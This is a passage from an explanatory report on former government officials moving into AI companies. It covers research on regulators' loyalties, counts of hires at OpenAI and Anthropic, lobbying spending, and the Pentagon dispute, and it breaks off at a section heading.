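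Shive and Forster found little sign that regulators took fewer enforcement actions against these companies, or fined them less, in the two years before and after the hire. They could count only public actions, so they conclude only that any favours were not flagrant.

### What carries over to AI companies

The banking result is the hardest to apply to AI companies, because it depends on a regulator that already watches the company closely. No American agency supervises OpenAI as the Federal Reserve supervises a bank. In Emery and Faccio's industry figures, software publishers are among the least regulated businesses in the country, with an average of 276 binding requirements and prohibitions in federal rules, compared with 70,175 for makers of pesticides and fertilisers. Emery and Faccio also found that companies appoint more former officials after an agency tightens its rules. One reason,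 proposed in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) and described by Boesler and Kearns, may be that complex rules and strict enforcement make people who understand them more valuable to companies. If Congress or the states regulate AI more heavily, former regulators should become more useful to AI companies, and the evidence from banks more relevant.

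The contract study is a better match, since the Army, Navy and Air Force signed the most valuable contracts in its data and are now buying AI. Dan Driscoll, who went from Army Secretary to OpenAI within a year, made a direct transition by the study's definition. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar did not, because he worked in the White House under President Obama, years before joining Anthropic. The results suggest that Cuéllar's government experience would not bring Anthropic extra contracts, so the company presumably hired him for other reasons. The prediction for Driscoll is less clear because the results for presidential appointees are so imprecise.

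Even so, nobody could repeat the study on frontier AI companies. Emery and Faccio needed about 4.4 million combinations of company, agency and year to detect a rise of two in 100. There are only a handful of frontier AI companies, and they have been hiring officials at much the same time. The study's main outcome was whether a company had any contract with an agency in a given year. Anthropic and OpenAI already had Pentagon contracts by August 2025, so later hires could not improve their record there on that measure. The comparison also requires several years of data from before the hire, and Anthropic was founded in 2021, after the study's data ended.

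Many of the people AI companies hire hold or have held posts that these researchers did not count. Emery and Faccio's data come from BoardEx, a directory of directors, top executives and other senior leaders. It might include a policy lead like Keller at a large company, but it could easily miss one who reports to an executive two levels down. Their list of agencies leaves out Congress and foreign governments, so it would not count the government careers of Jon Tester, a former senator on Anthropic's advisory council, or Rishi Sunak. None of these studies counts think tanks as former employers of officials, so Richard Fontaine's job at CNAS would not by itself qualify him. D'Este and colleagues point out that think tanks and strategy consultancies may also do unregistered lobbying, which their figures miss.

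Some of the most likely benefits to an AI company of hiring former officials are exceptions, such as an export licence or a delay to a rule. Emery and Faccio describe research by Cen, Cohen, Wu and Zhang (2023) finding that companies employing former officials coped better with disruptions to global supply chains, partly because they received tariff exemptions more often. The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic were a similar kind of decision. A former official who knew how such exceptions work could be very valuable to an AI company without winning it any contracts.

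The closest comparison may be Palantir, which sells data analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies, because its business resembles the national security side of an AI company far more than a bank's does. Eckstein and colleagues cite a 2025 Financial Times investigation into how Palantir and other defence companies have benefited from the revolving door. But we can't tell from Palantir's success how much of its growth came from the officials it hired, because we don't know how it would have done without them.

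## Whether old loyalties last: studies of other industries

Contracts and share prices may show that a company gained from hiring a former official, but they are weak evidence of whether the official still favours their old department. Researchers have mostly studied the reverse case, the loyalty of regulators to an industry they have worked for or will work for later. These two ties need separate treatment, because a regulator may go easy on a former employer out of habit or affection but has something to gain by going easy on a likely future one. If the invented Ruth Keller sided with the Pentagon inside her AI company, she could be acting out of old loyalty or hoping to work there again.

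### Going easy on a former employer

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) employs accountants to review the financial statements of publicly traded companies. Most of these reviewers used to work for one of the Big Four audit firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), which audit most of the companies. A former Deloitte accountant may therefore review statements that Deloitte has already approved. For *Conflicted Regulators* (2024), Kubic, Toynbee and Silva used freedom of information requests to collect the career histories of more than 250 SEC accountants, and studied over 19,000 of their reviews.

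The researchers measured missed errors using statements that companies later had to correct, which must have contained a mistake when the SEC reviewed them. According to the McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, teams without a former employee of the company's auditor caught the error 32% of the time, compared with only 16% to 19% for teams with one, depending on team size. In relative terms, that gap is wider than the "about 30%" in the researchers' own 2024 summary, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

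The connected reviewers asked fewer questions about the parts of the accounts that later proved wrong. When they did ask about those parts, companies were less likely to correct them. The reviewers also pushed back less on companies' replies.

These reviewers had little to gain by being lenient, since the company in front of them was only a client of their old firm. Toynbee suspects that the bias is unconscious. Shared training could also explain part of it, because a reviewer who learned to audit at Deloitte may find Deloitte's reasoning natural and overlook the same mistakes its auditors do. Keller might similarly accept a Pentagon argument because she would have made it herself, without any wish to help her old colleagues.

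The bias was strongest in a reviewer's first three to five years at the SEC, then began to taper off. It was also weaker among reviewers who had more work experience between leaving the audit firm and joining the SEC. This fading is good evidence that the old job matters, because differences between the companies under review would not shrink over a reviewer's career. In the McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, Toynbee attributes the fading to old professional identities weakening as new norms take hold.

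A less flattering explanation is that the most biased reviewers leave. Toynbee cites a 2021 New York Times report on tax lawyers who went from the Big Four to the Treasury, drafted rules that benefited their clients, and returned to their old firms with promotions. If some SEC reviewers also plan to return within a few years, the average bias would fall after they left, even if nobody who stayed had changed. In that case, some of the apparent loyalty to a former employer would come from plans to work there again.

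The SEC seems to take account of the problem only in a reviewer's first year. New reviewers had a 3% chance of reviewing a client of their old firm in that year and a 25% chance in their second, when the bias was still near its strongest.

In *The Missing Politics of Central Banks*, Adolph summarises his 2013 book, *Bankers, Bureaucrats, and Central Bank Politics*, which used data from dozens of central banks to study the effects of longer careers. Central banks with many former financiers on their boards had lower inflation, and those with many veterans of other public agencies tended to have higher inflation. Where labour movements were weak, as in the United States and Britain, unemployment was also higher under boards with many former financiers and lower under boards with many former bureaucrats. People usually join these boards late in their careers, so the results suggest that a long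 spell in one sector can still matter at that stage.

Adolph doesn't attribute all of this to socialisation. The summary of the book's chapter on inflation in industrial democracies describes the effect as a "likely combination" of beliefs acquired in earlier jobs and hopes for the next one. Central bankers' earlier jobs strongly predict their later ones, so they often go on to work in the industry they came from. Governments also choose central bankers partly for their views. A government that wants low inflation can appoint a financier who already favours it, in which case the financier's policies reflect selection rather than lasting loyalty.

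### Going easy on a future employer

A study of patent examiners shows that a possible next job can affect an official's decisions. Many examiners leave the US Patent and Trademark Office to join law firms that file applications for inventors. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked decisions on more than a million applications to the later careers of the examiners who made them. The office distributes applications more or less at random among the examiners in a narrow technical field, so an examiner can't simply pick easy cases from a favoured firm.

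Patent examiners who left for a law firm had granted that firm 12.6% to 17.6% more patents than they granted others. They approved about 76 to 79 of every 100 applications from their future employer, compared with about 67 normally.

This alone does not prove that examiners were thinking of their careers. An examiner might come to admire a firm because its applications were good, then both approve them and apply for a job there. Tabakovic and Wollmann tested this explanation in several ways:

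- **Nearby firms.** Examiners can't know which firm will have a vacancy, but they may know where they want to live. They were also lenient towards other firms in the same postal district as the one they eventually joined, granting those firms about 5 percentage points more patents. The figure for the firm that hired them was about 8.5 points in a comparable test.
- **University towns.** Examiners tended to find jobs near where they had studied, and those who later left were lenient towards firms in that area. Examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such pattern. Their choice of university came before any of the decisions, so the decisions could not have caused it.
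- **The job market.** Leniency was greatest in years when firms were hiring. Three times as many examiners found private jobs in a strong year such as 2005 as in a weak one such as 2009.
- **Quality.** Patents that went to an examiner's future employer received 21% to 27% fewer citations in later patents, a common measure of quality. The firms were therefore not getting more patents because their applications were better.

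The results for the job market are the hardest to explain by affection, which shouldn't rise and fall with the number of vacancies.

Even so, the main result depends on who eventually left, and lenient officials may simply attract more offers. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) avoids this problem by studying officials while they were still in government. It uses the salary threshold for the one-year ban on lobbying a former agency. Most civil servants are subject to the ban only if their basic salary is above that threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021, so an official who hopes to become a lobbyist has a reason to stay just under it.

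If employees didn't care about the ban, their numbers should change smoothly from one pay level to the next. Using the records of 22 million federal employees from 2004 to 2021, Kalmenovitz and colleagues found more people than expected just below the threshold in 33 agencies. They estimated that 49% of staff in those agencies responded to the ban and gave up about $6,400 in pay to avoid it. These figures are sensitive to method. In a draft from seven months earlier, they found the pattern in only 13 agencies and put the share at 32%. Employees close enough to the threshold to face the choice made up 11% of the sample in that draft.

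SEC staff are a useful comparison because the ban did not cover them until 2013, and their salaries clustered below the threshold only after that. SEC lawyers above the threshold, whose outside job prospects had suddenly worsened, began to bring more enforcement actions. This suggests that the possibility of an industry job had been making them more lenient.

### Officials who are tough and leave anyway

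Lucca and colleagues collected about 34,000 online CVs of people who had worked for American banking regulators. Moves to private employers rose in states and years with more severe enforcement actions, though by much less than recruitment into the agencies did. If staff were trading leniency for jobs, fewer should have left when enforcement was strict.

The researchers prefer an explanation they call "regulatory schooling", in which regulators gain from tougher or more complicated rules because these raise the value of their expertise. They call their test "admittedly naïve to some extent". One problem is that enforcement rises when banks are in trouble, which is also when banks most need people who can deal with regulators. The data also can't show whether the regulators who left had been strict themselves, or whether they had spared the bank that hired them.

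Trial lawyers at the SEC fit the same pattern. deHaan et al. (2015) studied their careers and, according to Tabakovic and Wollmann, found that law firms that defend companies against the SEC hire its harsher lawyers. This finding concerns the lawyers' general record, not how they treated particular defendants.

Duchin and Wang (2024), in *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway*, studied senior regulators at 50 federal agencies between 2000 and 2022. They counted regulators as "revolving" if they had worked in the private sector for more than six months both before and after the post. Agencies issued 53% more enforcement actions a year under these regulators than under others, after allowing for differences between agencies and years. Their rules were also more likely to be complex, which fits the schooling explanation. A later summary by Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang (2025), *Navigating the Revolving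 Door*, also concluded that the prospect of a private job may encourage officials to demonstrate their competence.

The 53% figure warrants caution because Duchin and Wang assigned each penalty to whoever was in charge when the agency imposed it, although a large case can take years and may have begun under a predecessor. Presidents also choose most of these people, and a president who wants more enforcement may prefer candidates with business experience. The sample size is unclear too, since both accounts give 1,338 regulators in one place and roughly 500 in another. The smaller number is more plausible as a count of agency heads, because 50 agencies whose heads stay about four years would have had only around 300 in that period.

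The definition also combines the two kinds of tie. A regulator who came from industry and returned to it might have been strict because of what they learned in the first job, because they hoped it would help them get the second, or for neither reason. We can't tell from this comparison how the same person would have acted with only one of the ties.

The findings on strict regulators and lenient patent examiners can both be true. An official can be tough on most companies, building a reputation that employers will pay for, while being gentle with the few they hope to join. Tabakovic and Wollmann could detect such favouritism because they knew which firm had filed each application. Duchin and Wang counted an agency's total penalties, which would hardly change if its head spared one company. So a record of toughness towards the AI industry doesn't show that an official was impartial towards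 the company that later hired them, let alone that they will stay loyal to government.

### Loyalty to government inside a company

Hardly any of this research follows officials after they join a company, and none of it measures whether they then favour their old agency. The closest evidence is the fall in bank risk reported in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, but the banks' own leaders may have wanted less risk.

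Japan would be a good place to test whether old loyalties last, because retired civil servants there rarely return to government. If they still favoured their old ministry, it would probably not be because they wanted another job in it. Incerti assembled records of about 12,400 moves by retired civil servants to new jobs from 2009 to 2019, roughly half of them to non-profit and public organisations. Many of the non-profits depend on government money, and some recruit mainly from one ministry. The records give only each person's first job after government, so a test of loyalty would also need decisions on which the ministry and the new employer disagreed.

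For now, the study of SEC reviewers is the best guide to what might happen in an AI company. Suppose Keller has to assess a Pentagon request to use her company's model for a sensitive purpose, and the Pentagon says that a human will check every output. If she behaved like the SEC reviewers, she would ask fewer questions about the checks and accept the answers sooner, without openly arguing for the Pentagon. This might go unnoticed, especially by Keller herself.

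The same study suggests that this bias would be strongest in her first few years and weaker if she had worked elsewhere in between. Many officials arrive well within that period. Eckstein and colleagues studied former officials in S&P 500 posts and found that the time between the two jobs was shorter for people from Congress and the Federal Reserve than for people from the SEC or the Justice Department, according to their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Someone who spends four years at a think tank before joining an AI company should have less of the old attachment. That is only a guess based on the SEC results, though, and a think tank that works closely with the Pentagon might preserve the attachment.

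Keller's loyalty to the Pentagon might not fade the way the SEC reviewers' old loyalties did. The SEC gave its reviewers a new professional identity, with a mission of finding errors in company accounts. A company's national security team may give Keller a much weaker one, since she would still spend her days on Pentagon problems, often with former colleagues. She also spent fifteen years at the Pentagon, and nobody has tested how long loyalty takes to fade after that much time.

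On the other hand, Keller would have less freedom to act on an old loyalty than an SEC reviewer or a patent examiner. Patent examiners have great discretion, and their supervisors approve most of their decisions with little scrutiny. Keller's colleagues in the legal, safety and sales teams would see the same request, and an executive might overrule her. That check would be weakest on classified questions, where her colleagues could not see her evidence.

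Old loyalties are harder to recognise in a company than in an agency because the company may have a financial reason to make the same choice. When an SEC reviewer misses an error at a client of their old firm, the lapse is some evidence of loyalty because it goes against the SEC's interests. If Keller advised her company to accept the Pentagon's terms, that would be weaker evidence, because the company also wants the Pentagon as a customer. A recommendation to turn down a profitable foreign customer because the Pentagon disliked it would be a clearer sign of an old loyalty.

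If career incentives drove Keller's views instead, her apparent loyalty to government could weaken or grow with the election calendar. Duchin and Wang found that senior regulators were 270% more likely to move from the private sector into government when a president of the party they supported replaced one from the other party. Keller would want to please the people likely to run the Pentagon next, who might disagree with those running it now. An attachment of the kind Toynbee describes should fade gradually, no matter who was in power.

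Researchers could test these predictions with a company's records of how it handled government requests. They would need to know who assessed each request, where that person had worked before, what questions they asked and whether the approved use later caused problems. Ideally, the company would assign requests to staff at random. Kubic and colleagues obtained their reviewers' career histories, and Kalmenovitz and colleagues obtained their salary data, through freedom of information requests to the US government. Private companies don't have to answer such requests, so this study would need a company's cooperation or documents disclosed in a lawsuit.

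## Counts of moves into AI companies, and the reasons given

AI companies do not publish lists of the former officials they employ, so researchers have to piece counts together from online profiles, government records and news reports. In *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), the Revolving Door Project, an American campaign group that opposes corporate influence over government, named 98 former senior Biden officials who had gone to work in the AI industry by 3 August. Nine days later, in *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026), the group put the number at over 100.

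### Former Biden officials

The group gave totals for four companies.

| Company | Former senior Biden officials | Some of the people hired |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 22 | Katrina Mulligan, from the Pentagon, who heads national security partnerships; Benjamin Schwartz, from the office that subsidised American chip factories |
| Anthropic | 14 | Joel Meyer, from Homeland Security, who heads work with civilian federal agencies; Tarun Chhabra, from the National Security Council |
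| Meta | 9 | Molly Montgomery, from the State Department, a director of public policy |
| Palantir | 3 | Thomas Puppi, from the Pentagon, a senior counsellor |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta account for 45 people, a little under half of the total. The rest work elsewhere in the AI industry, which the group defines to include chip makers, defence companies, lobbying groups, consultancies with AI clients and venture capital firms that invest in AI. "Over 100 officials" is therefore a fair figure for this large, loosely defined industry, but it is about twice the number for frontier AI companies.

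The researchers searched for people who had worked in the executive branch under Biden and now work for an AI company or sit on its board. They judged seniority from job titles and the scope of the work, then checked careers against professional biographies and government records. The individual entries are therefore easy to verify, but the researchers could have missed people who keep a low profile, and they asked readers to send in additions.

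The list covers one administration, so it leaves out congressional staff and officials who served only under other presidents. It also rules out comparison over time, though that would be hard anyway because OpenAI was a year old and Anthropic did not exist when President Obama's staff left office in January 2017.

A comparison with other industries would help more. An American president fills about 4,000 political posts, so 98 people are a small fraction of those who needed new jobs after the 2024 election, though the fraction must be larger among senior staff who worked on technology. Without knowing how many went to banks, law firms or universities, we can't say whether AI companies are unusually keen to hire former officials or were just large, rich employers growing fast when an administration ended.

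The group's stated aim is to persuade the next Democratic administration not to rehire these people for senior jobs. That is no reason to doubt the names, but it does influence how the group describes their work. The tracker refers to officials who "help AI companies shore up their political power". That description fits a director of public policy, but less obviously fits Steven Schram, a former State Department official who manages a child safety project at Meta.

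Republicans have drawn a different conclusion from the same moves. In March 2026 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that Biden's AI staff had gone to Anthropic "as soon as the admin was over". MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site, reported that the post had nearly 60 million views. A former Trump official had earlier called the company "a safe haven for Biden officials" in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats*.

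The tracker lists eight more hires at OpenAI than at Anthropic, which doesn't support the idea that Anthropic is the main refuge. Sacks's claim has better support if he meant people who worked specifically on AI, such as Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council, and Meyer, who set up the first AI task force at Homeland Security. Anthropic also had fewer employees than OpenAI in 2025, so former officials may have made up at least as large a share of its staff.

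Mulligan went straight from a Pentagon post to OpenAI in February 2024, before Biden lost power, so the change of president can't explain that move. Claw Times, summarising an investigation by the left-wing magazine Jacobin, reports that OpenAI hired more than a dozen people with national security backgrounds that year, though some may not have come straight from government.

### Are these numbers high?

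The nearest thing to a baseline is the study of S&P 500 companies by Eckstein and colleagues. Their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog reports that 7.7% of directors and executive officers had worked in government, or about one person per company. OpenAI's 22 is not comparable to that average, because Eckstein and colleagues counted only the top dozen or so people at each company, while the Revolving Door Project counted staff well below that level. If 7.7% of OpenAI's whole workforce had come from government, that would be hundreds of people.

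At the most senior level, frontier AI companies' appointments look similar to those of other large companies. Paul Nakasone, who is on OpenAI's board, would not stand out at a large bank or defence company. Neither would Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* (2026) reported his appointment to Anthropic's board.

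The difference may be how closely the new jobs match the old ones. Only 128 of the 495 former officials in the S&P 500 study, about a quarter, had moved to a company in the sector they had dealt with in government. Many of the AI hires that the Revolving Door Project describes moved directly into jobs on the same subject, such as Mulligan, who went from defence policy to defence partnerships. The group picked its most striking cases, so the true proportion is probably lower. But if the pattern holds, it favours the knowledge hypothesis over the reputation hypothesis, because a company that wanted only a famous name would care less about the match.

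### Hires with ties to Trump

The Revolving Door Project also runs an "AI Villains Tracker", which it describes as a list of people who influence the Trump administration on AI policy. The tracker therefore mostly records moves from industry into government. Common Dreams gives examples from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Scott Kupor, a former managing partner, now runs the federal government's personnel office, and a former engineering fellow became acting chief AI officer at the health department. Neither came from a frontier AI company.

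Moves from the Trump administration to frontier AI companies are known mainly from individual cases. Dan Driscoll and Dean Ball went to OpenAI. James Baker, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment under three presidents from 2015 to 2025, went to Anthropic. These cases are too few to show that companies prefer Democrats, because officials leave in the largest numbers when an administration ends, and the Trump administration has two years left.

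According to Varnham O'Regan, in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach*, Anthropic hired several former Biden staffers early in 2025, which irritated Trump officials working on AI. By June it was close to hiring a Republican as its head of government relations, but it called off the appointment and promoted an existing employee, Sarah Heck. Under the connections hypothesis, a former official becomes less valuable to a company when the White House changes hands. In this case, hiring former officials seems to have hurt the company, at least with the people then in charge.

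Anthropic later brought in Republicans in other ways. Besides appointing Liddell, it hired Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm with links to Trump, and gave $250,000 to the Republican Attorneys General Association in May 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project.

OpenAI has been strengthening its ties with Democrats. In September 2026 it hired Jessica Schumer, the daughter of the Senate's Democratic leader, to handle government outreach in the north-eastern states. Curi's *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) linked the expansion to efforts by both parties to regulate AI around the country. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI hires Chuck Schumer's daughter as lead government outreach during regulatory talks* (2026) pointed to the midterm elections, since a Democratic House could investigate technology companies and issue subpoenas. Meta gave $5 million each to two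 groups aligned with the Democrats and two aligned with the Republicans.

Counts can also miss relevant experience. Schumer was chief of staff of President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, but she came to OpenAI from Amazon, so counts of Biden officials and of direct moves from government leave her out. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry's All-Out Influence Approach* (2026) reported that the lobbyists and policy executives OpenAI had hired by April came from Meta, TikTok and Google. A company can hire people who know Washington from its rivals, long after any cooling-off period has ended.

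### Money spent on lobbying

Lobbying spending is a second measure of the companies' effort in Washington. Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). In the third quarter of 2026, it spent $2.11 million, about forty times that figure, while OpenAI spent $1.53 million and the chip maker Nvidia spent $2.15 million, all company records.

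These figures come from the companies' filings, as reported by Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). They add up to $5.79 million. The $7.5 million in the headline comes from the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting. Nvidia reports under a definition in tax law, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the one in the lobbying law, so the companies' figures are not strictly comparable. According to the watchdog group, the combined total rose 61% in a year.

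Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying. Google regularly spends over $3 million a quarter, and Microsoft has spent at least $2 million in every quarter since 2021, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. Anthropic reached Microsoft's usual level within three years of registering.

Lobbying spending does not track the hiring of former officials. Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026 and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, bringing their nine-month totals to $5.64 million and $3.75 million. Anthropic spent about 50% more over the nine months, although OpenAI had hired more of Biden's officials. One reason is that much of former officials' work never appears in a lobbying report. Advisers can stay below the 20% threshold for registering as lobbyists, and advising engineers on what the Pentagon needs is not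 lobbying.

*AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (PYMNTS, 2026) summarises a Financial Times analysis that attributed the rise to companies trying to prevent tougher regulation and influence rules on data centres and model testing. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said that AI is at once an export-controlled technology, an infrastructure project, a defence purchase and a liability problem, and that "no single playbook covers that". If so, a company needs people who have worked in several departments, which matches the range of agencies from which OpenAI and Anthropic recruited.

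Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI Action, complained that all of the money is on the side of no regulation. The lobbying filings can't confirm this because they list the subjects a company lobbied on without its positions. Anthropic reported lobbying on export controls, children's online safety and a bill to make data-centre companies pay their own electricity costs. OpenAI's subjects included copyright, safety oversight and antitrust protection for companies that share information with competitors. A company could be arguing for or against stricter rules on most of these subjects.

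### Europe

Some of the most prominent moves have been in Europe, but there are few counts of moves there. George Osborne, Britain's chancellor from 2010 to 2016, joined OpenAI around the end of 2025 to lead its work with national governments, long after the two-year restrictions on former ministers had lapsed. Rishi Sunak took advisory posts at both Microsoft and Anthropic, with similar conditions on lobbying the British government.

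The best-known tally that includes Europe counts news stories rather than people. Birhane and colleagues labelled 100 news articles about AI regulation for signs that companies were capturing policy. They found ten cases of the revolving door, of which six were American, three British and one French. Four of the ten involved officials who owned part of a company while in office.

These figures are weak evidence of how common such moves are. Twenty-five of the articles came from a larger collection that the researchers had shared among themselves, and these included six of the ten cases. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around three AI summits, and included the remaining four. The labels are also a matter of judgement. Two people read each article separately, and for 35 of the 100 articles they had no label in common before they met to settle their differences. At most, the exercise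 shows that the revolving door gets less press attention than complaints about red tape or broken laws.

The closest thing to an official count for the European Union is the Commission's published decisions on jobs for former commissioners. None of the decisions published up to June 2026 involved a frontier AI company. They do not cover national ministers like Cédric O, or the advisers who do much of the detailed work on legislation. Companies also reach the Commission through meetings. An expert interviewed in the study by Wei and colleagues cited a figure that 77% of senior Commission officials' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with the industry.

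### Fellowships and think tanks

Many people who work on AI policy start out in a small group of non-profits. The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people with technical backgrounds and places them in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. TechCongress places technologists with members of Congress. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began at the University of Oxford, trains researchers through short fellowships. RAND and CNAS employ policy analysts, some of whom later work in government.

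Critics mainly target the money behind them. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has funded Horizon, GovAI and AI research at RAND, and it paid for the launch of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Most of its own money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whom The Daily Beast names as an early funder of Anthropic.

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) uses CSET to make the critics' case. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022. While there, he hired Benjamin Buchanan from CSET to help write AI policy. He did so under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and non-profit organisations. According to the article, staff who arrived this way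 later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported, and some people considered the arrangement a conflict of interest.

Each link in this chain is plausible, but together they don't show that anyone acted on Anthropic's behalf. The company was about a year old at the time and had nothing on the market. People may have founded Anthropic, invested in it, paid for research at CSET and taken jobs in the White House because they shared a worry about dangerous AI, and that would produce the same agreement on policy without any favours. The critics still have a reasonable complaint, because if one donor pays to train many of the people who advise officials, the government may hear one school of thought far more often than others, however honest everyone is.

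Defenders of these moves reply that government has too few experts of its own. *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), a study of how the United States could mobilise experts in an AI emergency, found that government teams such as CAISI are typically small and overstretched, while frontier AI companies employ hundreds of relevant researchers. In a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, von Knebel notes that regulators struggle to match private-sector pay. He warns that officials will depend on companies if companies become the only source of regulatory knowledge. He thinks lending staff to government helps but raises the same revolving-door worries.

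On this argument, foundation-funded fellows give Congress an alternative to the companies' own experts, whom it would otherwise listen to. The reply is strongest where fellows return to universities or stay in government, and much weaker if many of them soon join the companies they advised on. A published record of where fellows work five years later would do more to settle the argument than further investigation of donors.

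Outside money can also come from the industry. An academic told Wei and colleagues that some government roles have no funding or depend on third parties, and that companies can help "fill the gap". A former congressional staffer thought that extra technical expertise in congressional offices sometimes made the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. Whether that is regulatory capture or good advice depends on whether the extreme proposals were wise.

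### What policy experts said

Wei and colleagues conducted their 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewees were one current and one former congressional staffer, four policy specialists in Europe, researchers, and staff of American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. The team did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time.

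| Channel | Interviews naming it (of 17) | What it means in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Persuading lawmakers that regulation would lose a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Paying for university research that suits the company |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of how a model was trained |
| Status | 7 | Trading on the prestige of executives and engineers |
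| Media capture | 7 | Using the press to promote the company's positions |

The revolving door was not on this list. Two experts said it was not yet a major issue, while others thought it would become one as soon as laws took effect. A think-tank expert said that whoever wrote the first AI rules would be "highly sought after", and expected movement between government and industry to approach the scale seen in defence. An advocacy group's executive compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few credible experts were independent of the industry.

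The experts correctly predicted that hiring would grow, but they were probably wrong that a broad AI law would cause it. Congress had still not passed one when the Revolving Door Project counted the 98 officials. Defence contracts, export controls, state laws and a change of president gave companies other reasons to recruit.

Former officials can also work through channels that ranked higher in the table. The same former staffer recalled a congressional hearing at which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had once fought cybercrime. They offered "a mix of genuinely helpful information" and points that served the company. This involved the revolving door, agenda-setting and status at once, so an observer would have trouble assigning it to one category. The revolving door may therefore rank low partly because of how the list separated the channels.

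Most of the experts did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy. The table shows how many of them considered each channel important, but it does not measure influence. They answered after seeing a list that might have prompted them, and nearly all of them were watching the companies from outside.

Written comments to federal agencies, one of the more visible channels of business influence, seem less powerful than people might expect. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments from companies, universities and others on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. It tested whether businesses were overwhelming regulators with technical material that nobody else could match. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society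 organisations cited more research and law.

Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea of information capture. They measured the comments regulators received but not how regulators used them, and earlier research on other subjects found that businesses have more influence on final rules than other commenters. If that is also true of AI, companies' influence must come from something other than the sources they cite in their comments. An obvious candidate is people whom regulators already know and who can explain the company's case in a meeting.

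### Why people move

Former officials who explain their choice in public tend to cite the influence they could have at a company. Ball told Axios in *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) that the frontier AI company is "a new kind of institution", and that he would work on OpenAI's policy and its internal governance. If a few companies make decisions about AI that governments struggle to keep up with, someone who wants to affect those decisions may get more done inside a company than in an agency. But someone who moved for the money would give the same explanation, so we can't infer much about motive from the statement alone.

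Pay, which makes it difficult to recruit specialists to government, as von Knebel describes, is equally a reason to leave. Shares add to the attraction, because an employee who joins before a company lists on the stock market can gain far more than a salary. They also give a former official a stake in the company's success, which a part-time adviser on a fixed fee does not have.

Some people had little choice about leaving. In 2025 the Trump administration closed Baker's office at the Pentagon, which studied long-term military competition. He joined Anthropic in 2026 to lead its analysis of how AI affects American institutions and competition with China, according to Washington Technology's *Former head of 'Pentagon's think tank' joins Anthropic* (2026). It was a poor time to hire him for his contacts, since the president had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products within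 six months. His new work closely resembles his old job, which suggests that Anthropic hired him for his analysis.

The Revolving Door Project accepts that cuts to the civil service pushed out some officials who had planned to stay, but argues that joining an AI company is still a choice because well-qualified people can find work outside AI and outside government relations. This argument is fair for a lawyer or an economist, but less convincing for someone whose expertise is in advanced AI or military technology, where the companies do much of the most important work.

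Government loses expertise with each departure, whatever the reason. When Thomas Lind, head of policy at the White House's cyber office, planned to leave in June 2026, Axios reported that this would further deplete the administration's technical expertise. With fewer experts in government, officials depend more on what companies tell them, which makes people who can talk to both sides more valuable to the companies.

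The Revolving Door Project proposes keeping these people out of senior posts in the next Democratic administration. This might make officials think harder before taking a job at an AI company. It would also weaken the career incentive for those who have already moved to keep the trust of government colleagues, because with no prospect of returning to a senior post they would have only the company to please.

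## OpenAI, Anthropic and the Pentagon: a case comparison

In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on classified networks for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI agreed, with conditions. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security, which restricts the use of its products. Because both companies employed former national security officials and faced much the same demand, the dispute is a better test of those officials' influence than counting them, which can't show whether a company would have acted differently without them.

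### How OpenAI came to work with the military

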